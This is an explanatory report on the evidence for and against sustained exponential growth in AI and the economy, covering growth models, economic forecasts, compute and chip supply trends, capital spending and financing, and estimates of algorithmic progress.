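# Evidence for and against sustained exponential growth in AI capabilities and economic output

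## What does sustained exponential growth mean, and who expects it?

Exponential growth is growth by the same percentage in every period, so the time a quantity takes to double, its doubling time, stays constant. The computing power that companies use to train artificial intelligence (AI) has grown roughly this way for years. Income per person in the United States has too, but much more slowly, rising by about 2% a year for 150 years, according to *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021).

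Researchers disagree about how long the growth in AI will last and whether it will make the whole economy grow faster. Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual economic growth over a decade range from about 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Part of that gap is real disagreement, and part comes from mixing up quantities that sound alike.

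### From growth rates to levels

Dividing 70 by a yearly growth rate in per cent gives a good estimate of the doubling time in years. An economy growing at 2% doubles in 35 years, and one growing at 7% doubles every decade, an example from Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*. Rates that look close together lead to very different places:

| Growth per year | Time to double | Size after 15 years | Size after 30 years |
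|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 4.5 years | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 times | 2,600 times |

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) recommend reading such a table from right to left, first deciding how much richer a country will be in 15 years and then working out the growth rate. A forecast that it will be twice as rich, which may seem bold, implies growth of 4.7% a year. If growth picks up gradually, the rate must eventually be higher. For example, if growth stays at 2% for the first five years, doubling by year 15 takes about 6.1% a year for the remaining ten.

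Moll and Imas use this arithmetic to make double-digit growth look implausible. It does help show what a forecast implies, but a startling result is only a reason to check the forecast's assumptions. American incomes have grown about 2% a year since the 1870s and are now about twenty times as high, which would have startled most people alive then.

### Slowing, steady and accelerating growth

One equation covers the main possibilities. Let S be the level of some technology, in units that make its starting value 1, and let dS/dt be the speed at which it rises:

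dS/dt = S^(1−β)

Dividing both sides by S gives the percentage growth rate, S^(−β). The number β (beta) measures how quickly progress gets harder as the field advances.

- If β is zero, the growth rate stays the same whatever S is. This is exponential growth.
- If β is positive, the growth rate falls as S rises. S keeps growing, but each doubling takes 2^β times as long as the one before. With β = 1 every doubling takes twice as long as the last, and the graph of S is a straight line.
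- If β is negative, the growth rate itself rises and doubling times shrink. This is faster-than-exponential growth. With β = −0.5, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last.

If β is negative, the ever-shorter doubling times add up to a finite total, so S becomes infinite on a definite date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this of a real quantity; the usual view is that the equation stops fitting at some point before that date. Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without any such date. For example, if dS/dt equals S times its logarithm and S starts at 2, S eventually overtakes every exponential curve but remains finite at every moment. The starting value can't be 1, because the logarithm would be zero and S would not grow.

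The simple equation gives exponential growth only if β is exactly zero, which would be a coincidence, yet some technologies have grown exponentially for decades. Jones explains this by adding research effort, R, which the simple equation leaves out. The growth rate of S becomes R^λ × S^(−β), where λ (lambda) allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. If β is positive, the growth rate falls as S rises, because progress gets harder, but increases with R, because more people are working on the problem. If R grows by a steady n per cent a year, the two effects cancel out once S is growing at λn/β per cent a year, and S then grows exponentially for as long as R does.

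Computer chips are the standard example. Between 1971 and 2010, the number of transistors that fit on a chip doubled about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. Jones reports that by the end of that period, each doubling took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. That implies a β of about 0.2. For the US economy, β is nearer 3 if λ is 1, because productivity growth held steady or declined while the number of researchers rose.

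So progress may have been getting harder even when the record shows smooth exponential growth, because rising spending may have made up for the difficulty. In that case, growth will slow when the spending levels off. In the same equation, if AI systems do the research, R rises along with S. In Ord's version, where AI does all of the work on a fixed stock of computers, growth becomes faster than exponential whenever β is smaller than λ, even though β is still positive.

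### Why an S-curve looks exponential at first

Bacteria of some kinds double every twenty minutes while food lasts. Jones points out that a colony growing unchecked at that rate would equal the mass of the Earth within two days. It runs out of food first, of course, and its growth traces an S: steep, then flattening towards a ceiling. The simplest equation for this, which Ord gives, is

dS/dt = kS − kS²/K

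where k is the initial growth rate and K is the ceiling. While S is small compared with K, the subtracted term hardly matters. At 1% of the ceiling the growth rate is still 99% of k. At half the ceiling it has halved.

Early data barely show that growth is approaching a ceiling. For example, a quantity that starts at one thousandth of its ceiling takes only about 3% longer to complete its first seven doublings than it would on a true exponential, a difference that measurement noise would hide. The ninth doubling takes about 60% longer than the first, and the tenth never happens because it would take the quantity past the ceiling.

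Fitting a curve to past growth therefore cannot establish how far away the ceiling is. That takes separate knowledge of whatever sets the limit, such as how much electricity is available or how much money investors will put in. The fact that every exponential ends also doesn't show that this one will end soon. Ord argues that if the ceiling is many orders of magnitude above current levels, a model can fit over the whole range anyone cares about and still be wrong in the long run. In this debate, "sustained" growth means growth that lasts long enough to matter, usually a decade or two.

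### Measures of output, and two kinds of gain

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services a country produces in a year. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital, and economists use it as their main gauge of technological progress, because it leaves out growth that comes merely from working longer or installing more machines. US GDP has grown by about 3% a year since 1947 and productivity by about 2%, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*

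Forecasters use different measures, so their numbers are not always directly comparable. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 forecasts. In one, economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimate that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to American total factor productivity (TFP) growth, or 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth. The labour productivity figure is higher because better technology also makes it worthwhile to invest in more equipment, which further raises output per hour.

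A bigger source of confusion is the difference between a level effect and a growth effect. A level effect raises output permanently, but afterwards output grows at the old rate. A growth effect raises the rate itself, so the gain compounds. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, use the light bulb as an example of a level effect. Productivity grew faster while people were adopting electric light, and the boost faded once everyone had it. They expect longer-lived effects from inventions like the dynamo, which other inventions build on, and the microscope, which made research itself more productive. Software is about 2% of the US economy, as Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) observes, and if its price fell to zero tomorrow, the economy would get a limited boost, closer to the light bulb's.

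Cunningham illustrates this with an example from a 2023 article by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek. Suppose AI makes people who do cognitive work 30% more productive, and such work accounts for 60% of the value the economy produces. Output rises by 18%. If that gain is spread over ten years and the economy would otherwise grow 1.5% a year, output after twenty years is about 59% higher than at the start, compared with about 35% without AI. If those workers also innovate faster, and this adds one percentage point to yearly growth, output nearly doubles over the twenty years.

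During the first ten years, though, the one-time gain of 18% raises annual growth by roughly 1.7 percentage points. Nobody could tell from that decade's GDP figures alone that the increase was temporary. A few years of strong productivity growth, if they come, will therefore be weak evidence of a lasting change in the growth rate.

### Who expects what

The Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu's estimate is near the bottom of the range. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) multiplies the share of tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving on each. By MIT's account, the result is a total rise in GDP of 1.1 to 1.6% over ten years, with productivity growing about 0.05 percentage points a year faster. An earlier draft put the ten-year gain in total factor productivity (TFP) at no more than 0.71%, a figure that still circulates. AI Frontiers compares it with a scenario of 18%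 yearly growth from Korinek and calls the difference 25-fold, but the 0.71% is a ten-year total. When both are expressed as yearly rates, the difference is more than 200-fold.

Moll and Imas consider growth of 4 to 5% a year a reasonable baseline for advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years, but stress that this is not a forecast. They quote Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that AI could push growth to 10 to 15%. They also quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essay "Situational Awareness" is widely read in the industry, as saying that the coming decade could bring growth of 30% or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100% a year. Median forecasts in surveys are much lower. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 study of five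 groups that include economists and AI company staff, found a median forecast of 2.5% in each group.

Acemoglu gives an estimate based on a method, while Amodei and Aschenbrenner describe what could happen, which they might still think fairly unlikely. Of the 14 forecasts in Cunningham's collection, ten put AI's contribution at 1.5 points a year or less, two put it at 2.5 and 2.8, and two put it at 18 and 30. The gap between 2.8 and 18 suggests that the forecasters disagree more about which mechanisms operate than about how strong an agreed mechanism will be.

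"Explosive" growth also has more than one definition. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, define it as growth above 30% a year, and think it is hard to justify confidence either that this will happen or that it cannot. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, define it as growth that is faster than exponential, whatever the rate. An economy growing at a constant 35% a year would meet only the first definition, while one whose annual growth had risen from 2% to 3% to 4% and was still accelerating would meet only the second.

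### Inputs, capabilities and output

People who argue about exponential growth in AI often treat three claims as one. The first is that the inputs to AI, such as chips, electricity and money, will keep growing. The second is that AI capabilities will keep growing. The third is that economic output will grow faster than it used to. Any of these can be true while another is false.

Computing is the clearest case of an input growing exponentially without faster growth in output. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer today has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s. That is nearly 27 doublings, yet American economic growth stayed near 2% a year throughout. Computers may still have contributed, since growth might have slowed without them, but even exponential growth this large in one input does not necessarily speed up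 growth in the whole economy.

AI capabilities might also grow rapidly without much growth in hardware. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and 20 co-authors (2026), including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, say AI systems doing AI research could possibly compress years of progress into months through better software alone. They acknowledge that superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress in general by very much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time. Moll and Imas believe an explosion in capabilities is already under way, but they still expect single-digit economic growth, because double-digit growth would require several demanding conditions about automation, spending and investment to hold at once.

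The claim about output also differs from the other two because it involves a rising growth rate. Output per person has grown exponentially since the nineteenth century, so more growth at the same rate would be nothing new. For chips and computing power, just maintaining the current growth rate would be remarkable. Growth in capabilities is harder to measure because intelligence has no agreed unit, so there is no agreed way to tell when it has doubled. Ord notes that recent growth models often avoid this problem by tracking how efficiently AI uses its computers, which leaves open how much smarter the systems become.

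## How fast is computing power for AI growing, and what could slow it?

Compute, the computing power used to train or run AI, is easier to measure than capability because researchers can count arithmetic operations or chips. The research group Epoch AI keeps the fullest public record. According to its *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated on 5 November 2026, the compute used to train the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. The table compares this growth with related trends, including the records for a single site from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

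| Quantity | Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for training the largest language models, since 2020 | 5 times | 5.2 months |
| Cost of training them | 3.5 times | 6.6 months |
| Computing power of the largest data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3 times | 7 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| Electrical capacity of the largest data centre, since mid-2024 | 2.3 times | 10 months |
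| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49 times | 1.7 years |

### Most of the growth comes from spending

If a company spends 3.5 times as much on its training run each year, and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing as the year before, the run gets 3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2 times as much compute. That is about 2.4 doublings a year, 1.8 from extra spending and 0.6 from better chips.

The match with the fivefold trend is a little lucky, since the figure for chips covers only the years since 2023. Chip performance per dollar also rose unevenly, staying nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But Epoch AI finds that over the longer period since 2010, training compute for AI models of all kinds has grown 4.4-fold a year, also mostly because developers spent more.

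Spending can't keep growing at this rate for very long. If a training run costs $1 billion today and that cost grows 3.5-fold a year, a run would cost about $525 billion in five years and $276 trillion in ten, more than twice what the world produces in a year.

The supply of chips sets a similar limit. If the computing power used for a training run grows fivefold a year while the supply of new chips grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of that supply doubles every year. Starting from 1%, the share would reach 100% in under seven years. The 1% is illustrative, but probably close for a very large run. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that Epoch uses as its unit. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. If that total triples in 2026, as it did in 2025, Colossus 2 will hold about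 2.5% of it. A run that used the whole site for five months would then use roughly 1% of what the world's AI chips can do in a year.

### The leading labs' share of world compute

A lab's computing power can grow faster than the total chip supply for some years if the lab takes a larger share of the chips. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has done this. Its data centres drew about 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its computing power grew even faster, roughly quadrupling each year, because newer chips do more work per watt, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

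Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives central estimates of the computing power five leading labs had at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents: 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI, which owns Colossus 2. Epoch thought that 12 to 16 million were running by then, since chips take months to install. The five labs' combined 6.1 million was therefore about 38% to 51% of the total, and the rest is the room they had left to expand their share. The estimates are loose, especially for Google and Meta, which also use their chips to rank posts and choose advertisements. Google also rents many of its chips to other companies.

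In an example from Epoch AI, the two leading labs start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world total. Sustaining the quadrupling would require the industry to more than double its spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch considers that feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

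Labs' computing power would keep growing, though more slowly, if the industry stopped increasing its spending. If chips kept improving at the recent rate, each year's purchases would provide about 50% more computing power than the previous year's, and older chips would keep running alongside them. Labs can also train better models with a fixed amount of compute as their methods improve.

### How long a training run can last

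The compute in a training run depends on how many chips it uses, how fast they are and how long they run. Training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year. On that trend they would last a year by about March 2029, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. Runs much longer than that make little commercial sense, because a competitor that starts later, with newer chips and better methods, can finish first or produce a better model. Epoch estimates that if runs stop lengthening, growth in training compute will fall from 4.8-fold a year to 3.2-fold. Training compute would then double about every seven months instead of every five.

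The analysis gives two 90% confidence intervals for the date, one from February 2028 to November 2030 and another from 2026 to 2036. The limit could arrive earlier because competition between products encourages short runs, and in one of Epoch's scenarios no run should last longer than six months. It could arrive later if chips and methods improve more slowly, because waiting would then bring less benefit. If runs could last three years, the limit would move to about 2031.

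Developers can make up for the lost growth by building bigger data centres or by training one model at several sites, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI with GPT-4.5. Both need more chips at once, so the leading labs' share of world compute reaches its limit sooner.

### Power, construction and chips

The largest AI data centres now draw close to a gigawatt, enough to power roughly a million American homes. A site that size takes about two years to build, so a company that wants one in early 2029 has to start building by early 2027. Much of what will open before the end of 2028 must already be under way.

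One of those projects, Meta's Hyperion site, suggests a slower pace ahead. It should reach 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028. If the record for a single site kept doubling every seven months from Colossus 2's 1.5 million in November 2026, it would be about 6 million by then. Unless another site overtakes Hyperion, the doubling time would lengthen to about eleven months.

Suitable sites are scarce because they need a large grid connection, permits, equipment and a builder who can start soon. Anthropic responded by using several smaller sites. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes five projects for the company, ranging from 168 to 430 megawatts and totalling 1.43 gigawatts. Different developers are building them at the same time in different power markets. This avoids the shortage of very large sites, but training across several sites is harder to organise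 than training at one.

Growth in chip sales has slowed from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull while Nvidia switches to its next generation, Rubin. In contrast, the computing power of the TPUs (Google's own AI chips) that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

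Demand doesn't seem to be limiting growth at the moment. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described an industry that could not buy enough compute despite record spending, and the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the early months of 2026. In November, demand still exceeded supply, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The shortage makes a sudden slump in sales less likely, but it also means that extra spending partly raises prices instead of producing more chips. Memory may be part of the problem. Its share of AI chip component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, though chips that carry more memory would also raise that share.

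American export rules restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China, where developers rely partly on domestic ones. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, built on its own Ascend chips, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. While chips are in short supply, other customers will buy those that China can't, so the rules affect where compute is located more than how much exists worldwide. They could slow global growth in compute later if lost sales led chipmakers to build fewer factories.

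### Who pays

Amazon expects to spend $220 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion and SpaceX up to $88 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). The total is up to about $828 billion, most of it for AI.

The companies' income has not kept up with their capital spending. Epoch AI compared five of them, with the software company Oracle in place of SpaceX, and found in June that capital spending was growing about 70% a year and cash from operations about 23%. On those trends, the group's free cash flow, which is the cash from operations left after capital spending, would turn negative around the third quarter of 2026. Epoch expected Alphabet to reach that point in early 2027 and Meta in the third quarter of 2027, but both already had negative free cash flow in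 the third quarter of 2026, as did Amazon and SpaceX. Alphabet was about six months ahead of the trend and Meta a year ahead, though one quarter can be misleading.

The 70% figure also explains the growth in chip supply. If spending grows 1.7-fold and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much, new computing power grows about 2.5-fold, just as the sales data show. To keep up that pace with chips improving at the same rate, spending would have to go on rising 70% a year. Stock analysts expect nothing of the kind, judging by the consensus forecasts in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*:

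| Year | Capital spending if it grows 70% a year | Analysts' consensus |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.78 trillion | $0.78 trillion |
| 2027 | $1.3 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
| 2028 | $2.2 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
| 2029 | $3.8 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
| 2030 | $6.5 trillion | $1.2 trillion |

If the analysts are right, the supply of new computing power will grow only about 1.5-fold a year from 2028, with nearly all of that growth coming from better chips. But their recent forecasts have been far too low. Their consensus for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion by July, according to The Next Web (2026). Forecasts several years out may also flatten simply because few analysts are willing to extrapolate a boom. The forecasts are therefore weak evidence that spending will level off in 2028, though they suggest that investors haven't yet priced in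 $6.5 trillion a year.

Long-term contracts suggest more spending than the consensus does. By the end of October, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count cited in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). About $1.3 trillion of it is for leases and $1.9 trillion for purchases, according to *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese account of the same count. Alphabet alone has committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. The total includes some things unrelated to AI, such as content licences. Some of Meta's leases also run for 30 years, so the total is weaker evidence about the next four years than its size suggests, though the commitments do make a sudden stop expensive.

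The companies have to raise outside money to spend more than they earn. The Decoder reports that Alphabet recently sold $85 billion of shares and that Amazon has issued bonds. All five companies in Epoch's analysis remain profitable because accounting rules spread the cost of a data centre over its working life. But investors are getting nervous. On 30 October, companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of concern about AI spending and partly because the chipmaker Intel issued a weak forecast. S&P Global (2026) argues that the investment cycle turns when the return on the next project no longer exceeds the cost of financing it.

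People in the industry disagree about whether money is already the tightest limit. The Information argues that it is, and estimates that data centres will need close to $7 trillion of investment by 2030. Epoch AI's study of Anthropic concludes that it is not, at least for the near term. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its revenue was less than $9 billion a year, and Epoch has since traced nearly $50 billion of debt that lenders provided for the programme.

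The largest loan shows how a young company can borrow so much. A company set up for the purpose borrows up to $34.5 billion from investors in stages, uses it to buy Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the debt. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has agreed to cover shortfalls on $30 billion of the loan if Anthropic stops paying. Investors provided the other $4.5 billion without that protection and charged 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected part. Lenders put up another $15.2 billion for the data centres, and Google covers part of the risk.

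Lenders will take some risk on Anthropic directly, but Broadcom guarantees 87% of the money in the chip deal. That makes the deal weaker evidence about AI's finances than its size suggests. If demand for AI fell, Broadcom would lose chip sales at the same time as it had to pay out on its guarantee. Google's parent, Alphabet, is now spending more cash than its business brings in. This kind of financing should work for as long as AI revenue keeps growing quickly, and lenders would probably withdraw soon after that growth stopped.

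### Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic's accounts are the best source on that revenue, because the company has had to publish them before listing on the stock market. It took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). But quarterly growth fell to 47%, from 144% in the second quarter.

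Anthropic's revenue also grew by fewer dollars in the third quarter than in the second. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) gives a total of $33.2 billion for the first nine months, which implies about $4.6 billion in the first quarter. Revenue therefore rose by about $7 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third. Under exponential growth, the third-quarter increase would have been much larger than the second-quarter one. Still, the third quarter's 47% growth would compound to more than fourfold a year, slightly faster than Anthropic's spending on compute, which Epoch AI puts at nearly $10 billion for the quarter and growing fourfold a year.

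Falling prices explain little of the slowdown. Price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the two quarters, and without them revenue would have grown by roughly 52% instead of 47%. A shortage of compute may explain more. The company bought capacity on short-term contracts that cost significantly more than its long-term ones, which suggests that it would otherwise have struggled to serve some customers. If so, growth could pick up as new data centres open. The second quarter may also have been an unusual burst as businesses took up AI coding tools, and demand may now be settling down. Another quarter of figures may not show which explanation is right, because new capacity arrives gradually.

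The expensive compute helped turn Anthropic's operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss of $567 million in the third, though $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations also contributed. The company has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Only $70 billion falls due within twelve months, and Anthropic has $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so it can pay for the coming year even if growth stalls. It could not meet the full commitment without several more years of rapid growth.

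### How far the projections to 2030 still stand

Epoch AI still says the trends in compute, cost and power are likely to continue through 2030, but in an analysis from May it called the growth of compute "not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon". The two views are compatible if the leading labs can keep increasing their share of the world's chips until about 2030, which depends mostly on capital spending.

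A training run that uses 1% of the new chip supply in 2026 and grows fivefold a year would need 16% of the new supply in 2030 if that supply keeps growing 2.5-fold a year. That is a lot for one model but not impossible. If spending follows the analysts' consensus instead, the run would need about 80%, which no company is likely to get. The projections look fairly safe until 2028 because much of the construction has begun and many of the contracts are in place. For 2029 and 2030, they require either spending far above what analysts expect or a sharp improvement in chips. Without one of those, growth of two- to threefold a year seems more plausible than fivefold. The limit on training time also makes slower growth more likely.

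A break in the trend will be hardest to spot in training runs, because Epoch has limited data on the most advanced proprietary models since early 2025. The fivefold rate may already have changed without anyone outside the labs noticing. Chip sales and capital spending are better indicators because companies report them every quarter. One weak quarter would mean little, since sales can dip between chip generations. If the doubling time for new computing power rose from nine months to more than a year and stayed there for a year after Rubin chips were widely available, it would be hard to call that a lull. Total capital spending well below $1.3 trillion in 2027 would be under the recent trend, and no growth in 2028 would be a clear break.

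Slower growth in chip sales might take years to affect the leading labs. When growth in sales fell from sixfold to 2.5-fold, OpenAI's computing power kept quadrupling because the company took a larger share of the supply. A second slowdown of that size would be harder to offset, since five labs already use close to half of the world's AI chips.

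## How much do better algorithms add?

AI developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. This is usually called algorithmic progress, although it also includes improvements in training data. To measure it, researchers choose a level of performance, such as a test score, find how much compute models needed to reach it at different dates, and fit a trend. If a score took 9 units of compute last year and takes 3 this year, efficiency has tripled.

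*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. The paper also cites a 2013 review by Grace of chess, Go, physics simulation and other fields, where gains from better algorithms had usually been 50 to 100% as large as gains from better hardware. For language models, most estimates are higher.

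### Effective compute

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Suppose the largest training run uses five times as much compute each year, which is about the recent rate, and better methods triple efficiency each year. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year, or about 3.9 doublings, of which better methods supply about 1.6. Next year's model should be as good as one trained with this year's methods on 15 times this year's compute. After three years, effective compute would have grown 3,375-fold.

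Limits on spending and chips may slow growth in physical compute to two- or threefold a year by 2030, which would make algorithmic efficiency matter more. If efficiency kept tripling each year, effective compute would still grow six- to ninefold a year. Researchers disagree about whether efficiency would keep tripling if growth in physical compute slowed.

### Estimates from 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year

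*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) provides the best-known early estimate. It found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which means efficiency grew about 2.7-fold a year. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and excludes post-training, the later stage in which developers teach the model to follow instructions and reason through problems.

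In February 2026 Ho reviewed the field in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The table shows his 2024 result, with an interval recalculated on newer data, and three studies from 2025: one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, one by Ho and other colleagues, and one by Aaron Scher. The last row is Ho's best guess, which also covers post-training.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range |
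|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3 times | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| Scher, 2025 | 20 times | 2 to 200 |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

Scher's estimate of 20 is a judgement based on several calculations. One of them, a weighted average across capability levels, produced the figure in the title of MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, but the median was only 16. At the other extreme, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts progress at about 1.6-fold a year when the training data and model size stay the same.

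The ranges are wide because developers rarely publish how much compute they used, so a trend line may be based on only a few models. In an extreme case given by Ho, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from this pair would give a fivefold gain in a month, or 244-million-fold in a year. Statistical models that use more of the data need stronger assumptions. One of Ho's papers assumed all labs were equally efficient at any given date, and Whitfill has argued that, because of this error alone, the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than the paper estimated.

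Ho himself finds his tenfold figure odd. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so tenfold yearly progress would make it about a million times as efficient, yet the two models' designs are fairly similar. He thinks better data explains much of the gap. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but now they filter them heavily, pay specialists for examples and have other models write training text.

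In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger model's output. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities while using 3% of the compute. But that 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model, so it overstates the gain.

### Gains that appear only at scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) raise a more serious objection in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They undid known improvements to a small Transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

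All the tested improvements together, including the switch to Transformers from an older design called the LSTM, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying their separate results would have given 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for innovations that the researchers did not test brought the total to about 76-fold, which is still 290 times too small.

They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. If the trend held up to the size of 2023 training runs, switching from an LSTM to an early Transformer would reduce the compute needed 352-fold.

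A second innovation mattered more at scale. In 2020, researchers advised developers to spend extra compute mainly on bigger models. In 2022, another group showed that the amount of training data should grow as fast as the model. Following the 2020 advice wasted little compute on small models but more and more on large ones, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that correcting it produced a 3.7-fold gain by 2023. Everything else they counted produced a 2.6-fold gain. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, and the two scale-dependent innovations account for 88% of it, measured in doublings.

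On this account, a lab that adopted the Transformer in 2017 and invented nothing afterwards would still have seen its measured efficiency rise every year, because its training runs were getting bigger. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes the resulting mistake, in which researchers take the growing advantage of one old invention for a steady supply of new ones.

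The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever-larger models that all use the same modern design, a "mixture of experts", which activates only part of the network for each piece of text. The models' efficiency grows 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but it stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer, so measured against the Transformer there is no progress.

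These results come from very small models, the largest with 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). The researchers extrapolated the trend to runs with roughly 100,000 times as much compute. Few people have tuned large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, the two innovations still accounted for most of the gain. They did not run experiments on training data, and their analysis stops in 2023, before reasoning models arrived.

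Ho also argues against a purely scale-based explanation because, by his account, AI improved in the year before his review without much growth in training compute. Better data would explain that improvement more easily. Scale dependence probably accounts for a substantial part of past gains, but these experiments are too small to show how much.

### Multiplying the two trends

Multiplying compute growth by efficiency growth gives the right answer for the past, whatever caused the efficiency gains, because the efficiency figure was measured while compute was growing. It can give the wrong answer in a forecast where compute grows more slowly. The table shows how fast effective compute would grow if growth in physical compute slowed, starting from the earlier example of fivefold compute growth and threefold efficiency growth. The columns differ in the share of the efficiency gain, counted in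 doublings, that depends on scale.

| Yearly growth in physical compute | None of the gain depends on scale | Half of it does | All of it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 15 times | 15 times | 15 times |
| 2.5 times | 7.5 times | 5.9 times | 4.7 times |
| 2 times | 6 times | 4.4 times | 3.2 times |
| No growth | 3 times | 1.7 times | No growth |

All the columns agree in the top row, so a record of steady growth in compute cannot show which one is right. They differ only when growth in compute slows, which is when forecasters most need to know. The right-hand column is probably too pessimistic, since some algorithmic improvements work at any size. The left-hand column, which many forecasts use, is probably too optimistic.

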